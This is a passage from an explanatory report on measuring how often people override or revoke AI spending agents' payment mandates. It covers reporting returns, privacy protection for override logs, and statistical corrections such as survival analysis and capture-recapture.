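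The decision delays need more caution, because the provider could link only 1,100 of the 2,000 revocations to an alert. Among those, the median delay was between one and 24 hours. The other 900 may include revocations prompted by holidays, money worries or mistakes that the principal found without an alert. Leaving out the "no alert identified" band would make the delay figures look far more complete than they are.

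The return should count only changes that principals ordered and list automatic blocks separately. It should also split the totals by length of mandate and by approval mode, since both affect the override rate. Payments that the bank authorised before revocation but the shop captured afterwards need their own row, because otherwise an ordinary hotel bill could look like a failed revocation.

### What the return would cost

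Most providers probably already have the mandate and payment totals, because they need them for billing and disputes. Delays take more work to measure, because the provider must link each revocation to an alert and may need the bank or wallet to confirm when the old authority stopped working. A small company could therefore report exact totals but measure delays for a random sample of revocations.

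Regulators could exempt companies with fewer than, say, 10,000 live mandates. This would protect start-ups but also leave out new and untested products, whose stop buttons may be the least reliable. A reasonable compromise might be to ask small companies only for the number of payments made after revocation.

Two companies could also report the same event. If the parent revokes a mandate in her wallet app and the wallet tells the agent provider, both companies might count the revocation. They would avoid this if only the company that received the instruction from her counted it. The other company would still report any payments that went through afterwards.

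### How companies could game it

To lower its revocation rate, a provider could hide the stop button three menus deep, or shorten its mandates so that dissatisfied customers let them lapse instead of revoking them. To shorten its decision delay, it could hold alerts until eight in the evening, when people are at home and answer quickly. They would learn of a morning purchase many hours late, but the reported decision delay would fall. The return therefore includes notice delays for all purchases.

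Inspectors could test the stop button without relying on the provider's figures. They might open 300 mandates as ordinary customers, revoke them at random times and attempt a payment on each one ten minutes after revoking it. If none of the payments went through, the true failure rate under those conditions would probably be below about 1%. Inspectors could also time how long it takes to find the button. They would need to use ordinary cards and make realistic purchases, because the provider might treat their accounts differently if it could identify them.

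California's experience with self-driving cars shows that a reported override rate can mislead. The state required companies testing these cars to report "disengagements", meaning times when the system failed or a human driver had to take over for safety, and published the results. For 2019, Baidu reported one disengagement for roughly every 18,000 miles, compared with about one for every 13,000 at Waymo, but these rates were weak evidence of which car was safer. Baidu had driven only about 108,000 miles and recorded six disengagements, while Waymo had driven about 1.45 million miles and recorded 110. The companies also tested on different roads and had to judge which takeovers counted.

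A similar ranking of spending agents could do harm. If regulators or newspapers treated a low override rate as a sign of quality, providers would benefit from discouraging people from intervening. Rewarding a high rate would be no better, because providers could raise it by sending needless approval requests that customers would refuse.

The better response is to publish the override rate without setting a target for it. Effect delays and payments made after revocation are more suitable for targets, since nobody benefits when an agent keeps spending after its principal has told it to stop. Even these need careful definitions, because if the effect delay were measured only until the provider's app displayed "cancelled", a company could meet its target by showing the message sooner while the payment token still worked.

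Some companies will object that it is too early for a fixed regulatory return, because few people use spending agents and the products change every few months. Those are good reasons to begin with a voluntary trial and review the definitions after a year, but weaker reasons to collect nothing, because companies cannot later report the times of alerts and revocations they did not record.

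## How much can be published without exposing individual spending

Companies that withhold override data could also cite their customers' privacy. A log detailed enough to time an override can expose the person who made it. The risk is much greater with a list of individual revocations than with a national total, and there are several ways to release data with a level of detail between the two.

### What a log without names can reveal

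Suppose the grocery agent's provider published its full log with the names removed. The parent's sister knows the agent bought flowers from one shop on 3 October and a birthday cake from another on the 5th. If only one household in the log made both purchases, the sister can read everything else the agent bought for that household, along with every change to its mandate.

The changes people make to an agent's spending permissions may reveal more about them than the purchases do. A cut in the grocery limit from $600 to $250 could mean that someone has lost a job. A revocation minutes after a large order of alcohol hints at an addiction. If one adult shuts off an agent that the other relies on, the log may show the start of a separation. A burglar could infer from a two-week pause when the house is empty.

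The best-known measurement of this risk is in *Unique in the shopping mall* (De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015), a study of three months of card payments by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. The data contained no names or account numbers and gave the day of each purchase but not the hour. Knowing the shop and day of four purchases was enough to single out 90% of people. Knowing the rough price of each purchase as well increased the risk of being singled out by 22% on average.

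Blurring the data gave only limited protection. De Montjoye and colleagues grouped shops into clusters of 350, widened each date to a 15-day window and put prices into broad bands. Four purchases then singled out fewer than 15% of people, but ten purchases, which an agent ordering groceries weekly would make in ten weeks, still singled out more than 80%.

*How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization* (2018) objects that singling someone out is not the same as identifying them. Someone unique in a sample may match other people outside it, and an attacker still needs another source that links the purchases to a name. The same critics blame poor anonymisation for the result, and in their *Supplementary Materials* (2015) they worry that exaggerated warnings will discourage useful releases.

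Their point about samples is less reassuring for an override log, which would normally cover all of a provider's customers. Some readers of the log would also already know the customers' names. *Health Data in an Open World* (2017) points out that a bank could probably recognise a customer's medical billing record from a handful of card payments for doctor's visits. A bank could recognise its customers in an agent provider's log in much the same way.

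Later work mostly supports the concern. *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019) describes how researchers found a politician's journeys in a public release of travel-card records, and three of his tweets would have been enough to find them. *The Third-Party Access Effect* (2026) reports that a few observations, timed to the minute, carry a high average risk of singling out a student in logs of online reading, with some students more exposed than others. Measuring short delays before an override requires times precise to at least the minute.

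Free text has become riskier to publish too. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that identified users of the forum Hacker News with high precision from their pseudonymous profiles and conversations, work that would take a human investigator hours. A provider therefore can't make a complaint such as "never buy that brand again, my son is allergic" safe to publish just by deleting the user's name.

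### What EU data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on the regulation, proposes three tests for anonymity in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Data pass if they contain no combination of details unique to one person, nobody can match them with information about the same person held elsewhere, and nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual from them. Data that fail a test need further analysis but may still be anonymous.

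These guidelines are a draft, on which the EDPB invited comments until 30 October (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). The underlying definition of personal data looks more settled, since White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states agreed in October to keep it in their coming negotiations with Parliament.

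The same file can be anonymous for one recipient and personal for another. A household's bank may be able to identify it immediately from "household 4417 revoked at 18:50 on 6 October", while a university may learn nothing from that record. Under the draft, a contract that forbids recipients to identify anyone can only supplement technical protection. The EDPB applied this principle in May, when the European Commission was preparing to make Google's parent company share search data with competitors. The EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), wrote to the Commission asking it to rely mainly on altering the data and to use contracts for the remaining risk. Talus added that measures designed for that case might not be sufficient elsewhere.

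Researchers who need records about identifiable people must follow the GDPR. Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a provider that recorded alerts to run its service may normally reuse them for genuine scientific research without showing that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. It still needs a legal basis, and a customer's consent to a narrower use may not be enough. Researchers should use anonymous data where that is enough, and otherwise replace names with codes. They may use directly identifying data only when strictly necessary.

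Limits on how long data can be kept are the hardest requirement to reconcile with measuring delays. Suppose a provider deletes alert times after 30 days. Of 1,000 revocations prompted by an alert, 700 come within a day of the alert, 200 between one day and 30 days, and 100 later. The alert times for the last 100 have been deleted, so an analyst who leaves those revocations out will report that 78% came within a day, when the true figure is 70%, and that none took longer than 30 days.

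The GDPR allows companies to keep data longer for research, but the EDPB would not accept research in general as the purpose. The company has to specify at least an area of research and regularly review whether it still needs the data.

As a compromise, the provider could make old records less precise instead of deleting them. Measuring a five-minute delay requires exact times, but for a ten-week delay, knowing the week of the alert is enough. The provider could store the time of each alert to the minute for two days, to the day for a month and to the week for a year. Each record would identify the customer by a code and leave out the shop and the goods. The records would still be personal data, but a leak would do much less harm.

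Sampling for privacy can also hide long delays. Anthropic drew a separate random sample from a limited period for each study in its pilot with outside researchers, according to its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). This makes it hard to follow a user from one study to the next, but it would also prevent a researcher from connecting an alert in May with a revocation in August. Anthropic says it would reconsider its privacy assumptions if it supported research that follows people over time.

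### Minimum group sizes hide rare events

The simplest protection is to publish a number only if it covers enough people. Anthropic drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. It needs both minimums because one busy customer could have enough conversations to meet the first.

Publishing figures only for groups above a minimum size leaves out unusual uses, as happened in Anthropic's study of agent autonomy. For overrides, these could matter most. If a new agent has 15 customers and 12 of them revoke its authority in the week after a faulty update, a 20-customer minimum for publication would hide an 80% revocation rate.

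Readers can sometimes recover a hidden number by subtraction, as in this invented table with a minimum of ten.

| Reason the customer gave | Revocations | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted purchase | 64 | 64 |
| No longer needed | 41 | 41 |
| Short of money | 12 | 12 |
| Illness in the household | 3 | Hidden |
| Total | 120 | 120 |

The published rows add up to 117, so the hidden number is 3. The provider could prevent this by also hiding the 12, but readers would then lose a usable figure.

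Subtracting figures in separate reports can also reveal one person's data. In an example from the EDPB, one report says a company pays its six engineers €550,000 in total, and another gives €480,000 for a team of five of them, so the sixth earns €70,000. A large group doesn't protect its members if they all did the same thing. If a table shows that all 25 users at one office had their agents capped, their colleagues know that each of them did.

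Anthropic tested its protections by giving privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of AI credit to try to identify people in the pilot's results. They identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular piece of open-source software. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially, which will make rare uses even harder to see.

### Differential privacy adds a known amount of noise

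*Differential privacy* is a way of adding random noise to a result so that it reveals very little about whether any one person's records are in the data. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one of them lacks one person's records. A method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

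A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, adding or removing one person's records can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely.

If each person adds at most one to a count, it is enough to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and peaks at zero, with a scale of 1/ε. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε and falls within 3/ε of zero 95% of the time. At ε = 1, a count of 10,000 revocations would normally come out between 9,997 and 10,003, which makes no practical difference, but a count of 5 could easily come out as 2 or 8.

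If one person can add up to *k* events, the noise has to grow to a scale of *k*/ε. Suppose 1,000 customers refuse 6,000 baskets in a quarter, with 900 of them refusing three each and the other 100 refusing 33 each.

| What the provider counts | Count before noise | Standard deviation of the noise at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who refused at least once | 1,000 | 1.4 |
| Refusals, up to 5 per customer | 3,200 | 7 |
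| Refusals, up to 33 per customer | 6,000 | 47 |

Counting only five refusals per customer needs less noise, but it removes almost half of the refusals, whereas noise of 47 is less than 1% of the full total. The provider should choose the limit in advance, because a limit copied from its busiest customer would reveal something about that customer.

Sums of money are harder to protect. The model quarterly return proposed earlier included 12 payments authorised after revocation, worth $900 in total. If one customer could account for up to $600 of such payments, the noise would need a standard deviation of about $850, nearly as large as the total.

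Delays are easiest to publish as counts in time bands, as in the model return. If the provider counts only each customer's first revocation in the quarter, each customer is counted in just one band, so the noise added to each count needs a scale of only 1/ε. This noise would almost certainly not move the median of the known delays into a different band.

An average delay needs much more noise, because one person who took 90 days adds 2,160 hours to the sum. Protecting that person requires noise with a standard deviation of about 3,055 hours. That noise causes an error of about 2.8 hours in the average over the return's 1,100 revocations with a known decision delay, but 61 hours in an average over 50 revocations.

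Each additional release about the same people weakens the privacy guarantee. Four quarterly tables at ε = 1 could add up to ε = 4 for someone who appears in all of them, raising the allowed ratio from 2.7 to 55. To keep the yearly total at 1, each table would need ε = 0.25, which would raise the standard deviation of a simple count from 1.4 to 5.7. That much noise is tolerable in national totals but makes counts for small groups unreliable.

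### Matching records without exchanging them

Some delays can't be measured from one company's records. Finding payments that the bank authorised after a revocation requires comparing the bank's payment times with the agent provider's revocation times. AP2's selective disclosure limits what each company learns during a purchase, but it does not make this comparison. The two companies could make it with *secure computation*, which produces a joint result while keeping each company's records hidden from the other.

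Suppose both companies hold the same code for each purchase, such as the one that links AP2's records. The calculation could work as follows:

1. The bank scrambles its codes with a secret key, and the provider scrambles its own codes with a different key.
2. They swap lists, and each scrambles the other's list again. The order of scrambling makes no difference, so a purchase that both companies recorded ends up with the same scrambled code in both lists.
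3. Each company splits its times into random-looking pieces and divides the pieces between two computers run by separate organisations. Neither computer can read a time alone, but together they can work out whether each payment came after the revocation.
4. The computers reveal only the number of late payments.

The drawback of the secure calculation is that nobody can inspect the individual cases. If the bank's clock is three minutes fast, it will record a payment authorised at 13:58 as 14:01. If the parent revoked the mandate at 14:00, the calculation will wrongly count that payment as coming after the revocation. An analyst with the raw records might notice a cluster of payments only a minute or two after revocation, but the secure calculation would return only a total that was too high. The companies would need to compare their clocks beforehand and report how many purchases they could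 not match.

Secure computation also doesn't prevent the published total from revealing information about individuals. If the companies publish a count of one late payment, a customer's relatives may guess whose it was, so small totals still need added noise or a minimum group size.

### Letting approved researchers see the raw data

A protected research facility avoids many of these problems by letting approved analysts work with individual records. In an example from the EDPB, qualified researchers submit a detailed plan to get access to a public agency's data about pupils. They sign confidentiality agreements and work remotely in a secure system. They can download aggregated results but not personal data, and they must publish their findings. Research on health or other especially sensitive data also needs ethical approval, and this requirement could apply to an override log that shows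 pharmacy purchases.

Analysts in such a facility could find the fast clock, examine each of the 12 late payments, and follow a household from the first alert to the last charge. But approval takes time, few outsiders can check the work, and a facility that combines bank and agent records would be an attractive target for hackers. Tables that researchers take out would need the same protection as any other publication.

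Anthropic's pilot kept researchers further from the data by giving them only aggregated results. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote questions, which Claude answered for about 250,000 conversations per group. The researchers first tried their questions on a public collection of chats. A spending facility could similarly let researchers practise on an invented log.

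The arrangement protects users well, but outsiders can't easily check the answers. Anthropic removed all the results for one Oxford question because it suspected a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions. Researchers who never see the conversations would struggle to detect such an error or to confirm that the removal was right.

### Which figures could be public

If each person adds at most one event and ε is 1, the added noise will usually be less than 10% of a count above 30, and less than 1% of a count above 300. A count of five would be a poor basis for an override rate even without added noise, because chance alone would typically change it by about two from one quarter to the next.

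| Question | Could a public table answer it? |
|---|---|
| How often do people nationally override their agents? | Yes |
| What share of revocations came within an hour or a day? | Yes |
| Do rates differ by AI model or length of mandate? | Yes, for large groups |
| How many payments passed after revocation? | Only roughly if there were few |
| How often do people override purchases at one shop? | Rarely, except at the largest shops |
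| What happened in one household after an alert? | No, this needs a research facility |

Privacy therefore justifies withholding the log itself, but not all statistics drawn from it. Anthropic has released aggregate findings from about 400,000 programming sessions by about 235,000 people, and NPCI publishes monthly payment figures for each Indian bank. A provider's overall revocation rate gives some information about the provider and almost none about any one customer, so an objection to publishing it is more likely to be commercial.

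A very small provider has a stronger case, since all of its counts may be low. A regulator could collect its figures in confidence and publish them combined with those of similar companies.

The provider in the model return could publish all its counts with noise added, provided it limited how much each customer could contribute to them. The noise would make the smallest counts, such as the 12 late payments, only rough figures. The provider would do better to report the $900 to the regulator in confidence.

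## Estimating the whole from partial records

Even if every provider published its totals, each total would cover only that company's customers and the overrides that reached its systems. To estimate how often people override spending agents across a country, an analyst would have to join records from several companies and correct for what they leave out. Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they count cases of a disease from hospital and laboratory records, and many of the methods below are standard in their field. The examples use invented numbers unless they come from a named study.

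### The minimum event record

The corrections depend on a few facts about each override. The table lists them for the override in which the parent revoked the grocery agent's mandate after it bought forty tins of cat food.

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Event number | E-20781 | Removing repeated copies of one message |
| Mandate code | M-5530 | Connecting a pause to a later revocation |
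| Principal code | P-208 | Recognising a household with several mandates |
| Event type | Revocation | Separating caps, pauses, revocations and refusals |
| Who ordered it | Principal | Excluding acts by a bank, a provider or software |
| Limit before and after, and amount already spent | $600 a month, then none; $240 spent | Showing how much authority the override removed |
| Times of trigger, alert, order and effect | 09:00, 09:02, 14:00, 14:05 | Calculating the three delays |
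| Payments afterwards | None | Checking that the override worked |

To calculate a rate, the analyst also needs the start and end of every mandate.

Some payment companies already record when a customer's permission to take payments is revoked. TrueLayer lets businesses collect payments directly from customers' bank accounts under such a permission, called a mandate. According to TrueLayer's *Mandate webhooks*, its message about a revocation gives an event number, the mandate, the time and the source, which can only be "client" (the business) or "provider" (the bank). If a customer cancelled through a shop's website, the source would presumably be "client", and if she used her banking app, it would presumably be "provider". Neither entry would show whether she made the decision or the shop or bank did.

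Dakota, a payments platform for businesses, offers mandates designed for agents. Its *Amend a mandate* describes a version history that keeps the old limit whenever a customer changes it. Before Dakota added this, changing a limit meant cancelling the mandate and creating another, so a changed limit looked like a revocation followed by a new grant. The published fields for a mandate show who revoked it but not when, which an analyst would need to know to measure any delay.

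Dakota's documentation also shows why the amount already spent matters. If the agent has spent $240 and the parent lowers its monthly limit from $600 to $200, the agent can't spend anything more until the next month, so a change logged as a cap has the effect of a pause.

### Joining records from different companies

A provider's records are easiest to join with a bank's when both companies store the same code. AP2's *Payment Mandate* requires every payment receipt to carry a hash that ties it to one closed mandate. But a revocation produces no payment, so this hash cannot connect the two companies' records of it. To match those records, both companies would have to store the same code for the open mandate.

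Without a shared code, the analyst has to judge which records describe the same event. Fellegi and Sunter published the classic method in 1969, and it is still one of the most popular, according to *A Primer on the Data Cleaning Pipeline* (2023). The method compares pairs of records, one from each file, and calculates how much more likely their similarities would be if they described the same event than if they described different events.

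Suppose a bank has 300 records of overrides, an agent provider has 400, and 120 events appear in both files. There are 300 × 400 = 120,000 possible pairs, of which 120 are true matches, so the odds that a random pair matches are 1 to 999. Two comparisons change those odds:

- The last four digits of the card agree in 95% of true matches but only 0.01% of other pairs, a ratio of 9,500.
- The recorded times are within ten minutes of each other in 80% of true matches but only 1% of other pairs, a ratio of 80.

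If the card digits and the time both agree, the odds become 9,500 × 80 to 999, or about 760 to 1 in favour of a match. If the bank has removed the card digits to protect privacy, agreement on the time alone gives odds of 80 to 999, or about a 7% chance of a match. Multiplying the ratios assumes that agreement on the digits is unrelated to agreement on the time, both among true matches and among other pairs.

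The analyst then sets two thresholds. Pairs that score above the upper one count as links, pairs below the lower one do not, and people check the rest by hand. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) explains that the method keeps this middle group as small as possible for a chosen error rate. *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) notes that choosing the thresholds is partly subjective. The original method also often links several records to one. For example, if the parent caps the agent's spending at 14:00 and revokes its mandate at 14:04, a single block in the bank's file at 14:05 could match both actions.

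Secure matching can keep each company's records hidden from the other, but the version described earlier needs an exact shared code.

Duplicates also arise within one company's file. Someone may press "stop" twice, or the software may resend a message after a lost connection. Under TrueLayer's *Revoke a payment mandate*, businesses are asked to attach a code to each request so that they can repeat it safely, and nobody can reinstate a revoked mandate. A household that wants to stop payments for a two-week holiday may therefore have to revoke the mandate and create a new one. The principal code would show that the same household returned, but the analyst would still need a rule for deciding whether the gap was a pause.

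### Correcting for how long mandates last

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) reports that financial technology companies are building cards that give agents authority over anything from a single transaction to a recurring budget. Counting every mandate equally would therefore combine very different periods of exposure.

Suppose a provider has 1,000 mandates. Of these, 600 last one day, 400 last ten days, and principals revoke 40 in all. Ignoring the few days lost to revocations, the two rates are:

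40 / 1,000 = 4% per mandate

40 / (600 × 1 + 400 × 10) = 40 / 4,600 = about 0.9% per mandate-day

Epidemiologists call the rate per mandate an *incidence proportion* and the rate per mandate-day an *incidence rate*. Oregon State University's *Measures of Disease Frequency* teaches the two separately. EUPATI's *Incidence*, a lesson for patients, explains that a proportion needs a stated period, because a 7% risk of a heart attack is very high over one year but low over 30. The 4% above has no single period because it combines risks over one day with risks over ten days.

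If the provider has 900 one-day mandates and 100 ten-day mandates the following year, the total falls to 1,900 mandate-days. At the same daily rate, principals would revoke about 17 mandates, or 1.7%. The rate per mandate would fall by more than half, although principals would be just as likely to revoke a mandate on any given day.

The daily rate can also mislead because people may be more likely to revoke a new mandate than an old one. If all 40 revocations happened on the first day of a mandate, the rate was 4% over the 1,000 first days and zero over the 3,600 later days. The 0.9% average describes neither period, so the provider should publish separate rates for new and older mandates.

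### Including the purchases nobody stopped

Suppose researchers identify 100 unwanted purchases, by planting errors or reviewing receipts, and follow each for 30 days. Principals stop the agent after 40 of them, with a median delay of two hours, and don't react to the other 60 within that time. As in the field experiment described earlier, the median delay for all 100 is longer than the study period, because fewer than half led to an override. A fairer summary is that principals responded to 20% of the purchases within two hours and to 40% within 30 days.

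A *survival curve* shows the same result as a line. It starts at 100%, before any overrides, and steps down with each one. In this example it reaches 80% after two hours and 60% by day 30. It never reaches 50%, so the chart doesn't show a median.

Survival curves are especially useful when researchers have followed some purchases for longer than others. Suppose people react to 20 of 100 unwanted purchases in the first week. Researchers follow 40 of the remaining 80 for only that week, because those purchases were the most recent when the study ended. People react to 4 of the other 40 in the second week. Dividing 24 by 100 would count the 40 recent purchases as if people had ignored them for two weeks.

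The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier method. It calculates the share that remains unstopped in each period among the cases still under observation, then multiplies those shares:

(1 − 20/100) × (1 − 4/40) = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

People react to an estimated 28% of unwanted purchases within two weeks. *Inverse probability of treatment-weighted competing risks analysis*, a medical study, gives the general formula, which multiplies together the values of 1 − *d*/*n* at each time an event occurs, where *d* is the number of events and *n* is the number of cases still at risk. The method assumes that cases that drop out resemble those that remain, which is reasonable here if they dropped out only because the purchases were recent.

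### Expiry competes with revocation

Expired mandates need different handling from cases lost from view, because nobody can revoke a mandate after it expires. Statisticians call expiry a *competing outcome* because it prevents revocation, the event being measured.

Suppose 100 mandates start on the same day. Principals revoke 10 of them before day 10, when another 60 expire. By day 30 principals have revoked 6 of the remaining 30, leaving 24 in force. If the analyst treats the expired mandates as lost from view, the Kaplan–Meier calculation is:

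(1 − 10/100) × (1 − 6/30) = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

This suggests that people revoked 28% of mandates, but they revoked only 16. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* explains that researchers have interpreted such figures as probabilities in an ideal world where the other outcomes do not exist. Here, that would be a world where mandates never expire. Even then, 28% would be right only if people with short mandates would have gone on to revoke them at the same rate as people with long ones. That is doubtful, because some people let a mandate lapse instead of revoking it.

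*Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions*, which discusses the same error in COVID-19 research, recommends the *cumulative incidence function* instead, which gives the probability that a revocation happens by a given date, allowing for the chance that expiry comes first. With every mandate followed for 30 days, this probability is simply 16%. The other 84% include 60 mandates that have expired.

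The 16% still depends on how long mandates last, so the analyst should publish it with the share that expired and the rate per mandate-day.

### Who is in the data

A provider's customers are not a random sample of AI agent users. One company's users may be mostly early adopters or mostly firms, and a larger log doesn't correct this. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found that two very large surveys overestimated vaccination by double digits despite taking steps against selection bias. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng called this the "Big Data Paradox". *Bayesian predictive inference when integrating a non-probability sample and a probability sample* (2023) explains that selection bias accounts for a growing share of the error as an unbalanced sample gets larger.

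Suppose a provider's log covers a million mandates held by firms and households.

| | Firms | Households |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mandates in the provider's log | 70% | 30% |
| Share of all mandates in the country | 20% | 80% |
| Override rate in the log | 10% | 4% |

The log's overall rate is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 4% = 8.2%. With a million mandates, the usual 95% interval is about 8.1% to 8.3%, which looks very precise. Weighting by the national shares instead gives 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 4% = 5.2%. A random sample of only 1,000 mandates would usually give an estimate within 1.4 percentage points of 5.2%.

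Replacing the log's shares with the national ones is called *reweighting*. Each household mandate counts as 80/30, or about 2.7 mandates, and each firm's mandate as 20/70, or about 0.3. *nonprobsvy* (2025), which describes software for such samples, notes that most approaches assume data on the whole population are available. This is a serious obstacle for spending agents because nobody appears to have published a national count of mandates by type of user.

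Reweighting also can't correct for differences between the members of a group who appear in the log and the rest of that group. If the households in the log are early adopters who check every receipt, and households nationally override only 2% of mandates, the true overall rate is 3.6%, but the weighted estimate would still be 5.2%. The same problem arises if this provider's stop button is unusually easy to find. If the log contained no households, reweighting couldn't account for them.

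A small survey could help with all of this by asking a few thousand randomly chosen people whether they use an agent, which one, and whether they have recently stopped it. The analyst could use the answers to see who is missing from the log, and use the log for the exact times that people forget.

### Heavy users can dominate a sample

A random sample of purchases overrepresents people who buy often. Suppose 900 people each make two purchases a month through an agent, and 100 people each make 82. The heavy users are 10% of the people but make 82% of the purchases. If 40% of the heavy users and 5% of the others paused their agents last year, then 8.5% of all users did. An analyst who drew purchases at random and checked whether each buyer had paused an agent would get about 34%.

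If the records include a principal code, the analyst can divide each sampled purchase's weight by the number of purchases that person made, which brings the estimate back to 8.5%. Without the code, the analyst can't tell a heavy user's purchases from those of many different people.

### Changed rules can look like changed behaviour

PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that in November 2026, JPMorgan Chase was blocking AI agents from shopping with credit cards whose details customers had given them. An agent provider would see payments fail, and might then see customers revoke mandates that no longer worked. Those revocations would be real decisions by customers, but poor evidence that they had lost trust in their agents.

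Comparing customers of different banks would help. Suppose weekly revocations rise from 1% to 6% among customers of a bank that introduces such a block, and from 1% to 1.5% among everyone else. The block probably accounts for about 4.5 percentage points of the rise, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

Software updates can have a similar effect. In an earlier version of Dakota's service, revoking a mandate also cancelled outstanding payments, according to *Cancel a mandate (ALPHA)*. Under the newer rules in *Cancel a mandate (BETA)*, payments stay scheduled and fail when they fall due. If a customer revokes a mandate with three payments scheduled, the old system would cancel all three, while the new one would later record three failures. An analyst who counted failures after revocation as attempts to overspend would see a surge after the update. Recording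 the software version and the date of every rule change would make such breaks easier to find.

### Estimating the overrides that neither company recorded

None of these corrections shows how many overrides are missing from every log. An analyst can estimate that number from the overlap between two lists, using a method ecologists developed to count animals when they couldn't catch all of them. Ecologists mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many marked ones appear in a second catch.

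Take the bank's 300 overrides and the provider's 400, with 120 in both.

| | In the provider's list | Not in the provider's list |
|---|---|---|
| In the bank's list | 120 | 180 |
| Not in the bank's list | 280 | Unknown |

The provider recorded 120 of the bank's 300 overrides, or 40%. If it also recorded 40% of all overrides, its 400 records imply a total of

300 × 400 / 120 = 1,000.

The two lists together contain 580 different overrides. The Petersen estimator, which dates from 1896, gives a total of about 1,000, so about 420 appear in neither list. The 95% interval for the total is roughly 880 to 1,120, accounting for chance alone. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) explains that the estimator assumes the lists are independent, meaning that an override in the bank's list is no more or less likely than any other to be in the provider's.

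The method also requires accurate matching. If the analyst missed 20 of the 120 true matches, the estimate would rise to 300 × 400 / 100 = 1,200. Both companies must also have had a chance to record each override. If 100 of the provider's 400 came from customers of other banks, the analyst should remove them. The estimate for customers that both companies serve would then be 300 × 300 / 120 = 750.

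Independence is the hardest condition to meet, and it can't be tested with only two lists. The analyst can instead calculate the total under different assumptions about how strongly the lists are related. The *odds ratio* in the next table is the odds that the provider recorded an override if the bank did, divided by the odds if the bank did not. A ratio of 1 means the lists are independent, and a higher ratio means an override in one list is more likely to be in the other.

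| Assumed odds ratio | Overrides in neither list | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 210 | 790 |
| 1 | 420 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 840 | 1,420 |
| 3 | 1,260 | 1,840 |

All four rows fit the observed records equally well. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) runs a similar check on real data and notes that estimates are too low when the lists are positively dependent. For overrides, publishing the whole range would be more honest than publishing only the figure of 1,000.

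The two lists can be dependent even if the companies have no contact with each other. Suppose firms and households each make 500 overrides. For firms, the bank records 250, the provider records 350, and 175 appear in both lists. For households, each company records 50, and 5 appear in both. Within each group the lists are independent, and the method correctly estimates 500 overrides. If the analyst combines the groups, the lists contain 300 and 400 overrides with 180 in common, and the estimate is 667 instead of 1,000. Firms' overrides are more likely than households' to appear in both lists, which makes the combined lists look more complete than they are.

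Separating the groups fixes this, but the household estimate now depends on only five matches. If there had happened to be three, the estimate would have been 833 instead of 500.

### When one list feeds the other

Sharing data between companies can make the estimate worse. Return to the original lists, and suppose there really were 1,000 overrides. The provider now starts notifying the bank about some revocations, which adds 140 of the provider's 280 unmatched overrides to the bank's list. The bank has 440 records, the provider still has 400, and 260 appear in both. The estimate becomes

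440 × 400 / 260 = 677,

even though nothing has changed except the notifications. If the companies shared every record, both lists would contain the same 580 overrides, and the estimate would be 580. The other 420 would have vanished from the statistics. A shared record such as the one that EMVCo proposes could therefore be excellent for counting known overrides but useless as a second, independent list.

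Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call people "precaptured" when one organisation refers them to another, because finding them in the second list adds no information about how many people the lists miss. They recommend recording the source of each referral and the dates on which people appeared in each list. The event record should likewise show whether a company received an order from the principal or from another company. The analyst could then remove the 140 forwarded records and recover the estimate of 1,000.

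Dependence can also make the estimate too high. Someone who has frozen her card at the bank may not bother to revoke the mandate in the agent's app, which would make the overlap between the two records too small. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* describes a study of breast cancer cases in which one pair of lists gave a total of 958, while two other pairs gave 814 and 766. The researchers found negative dependence between the lists that produced 958. When they merged those two lists and compared the result with the third, the estimate was 803.

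A third list makes such checks possible, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three. For spending agents, the third list might come from wallet companies or a panel of households. But a third list doesn't guarantee a reliable answer. Jones and colleagues used treatment, arrest and probation records of 192,551 problem drug users in England. Four statistical models fitted the records perfectly but gave totals ranging from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rule for selecting a model would have led to the highest total, which experts considered infeasible.

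In simulated records for a population of 200,000, one organisation referred people to another. The usual rule for choosing a model would have selected one that estimated the total at 306,500. A model that correctly described the referrals estimated 199,800, but nobody could have told from the records alone which model to choose.
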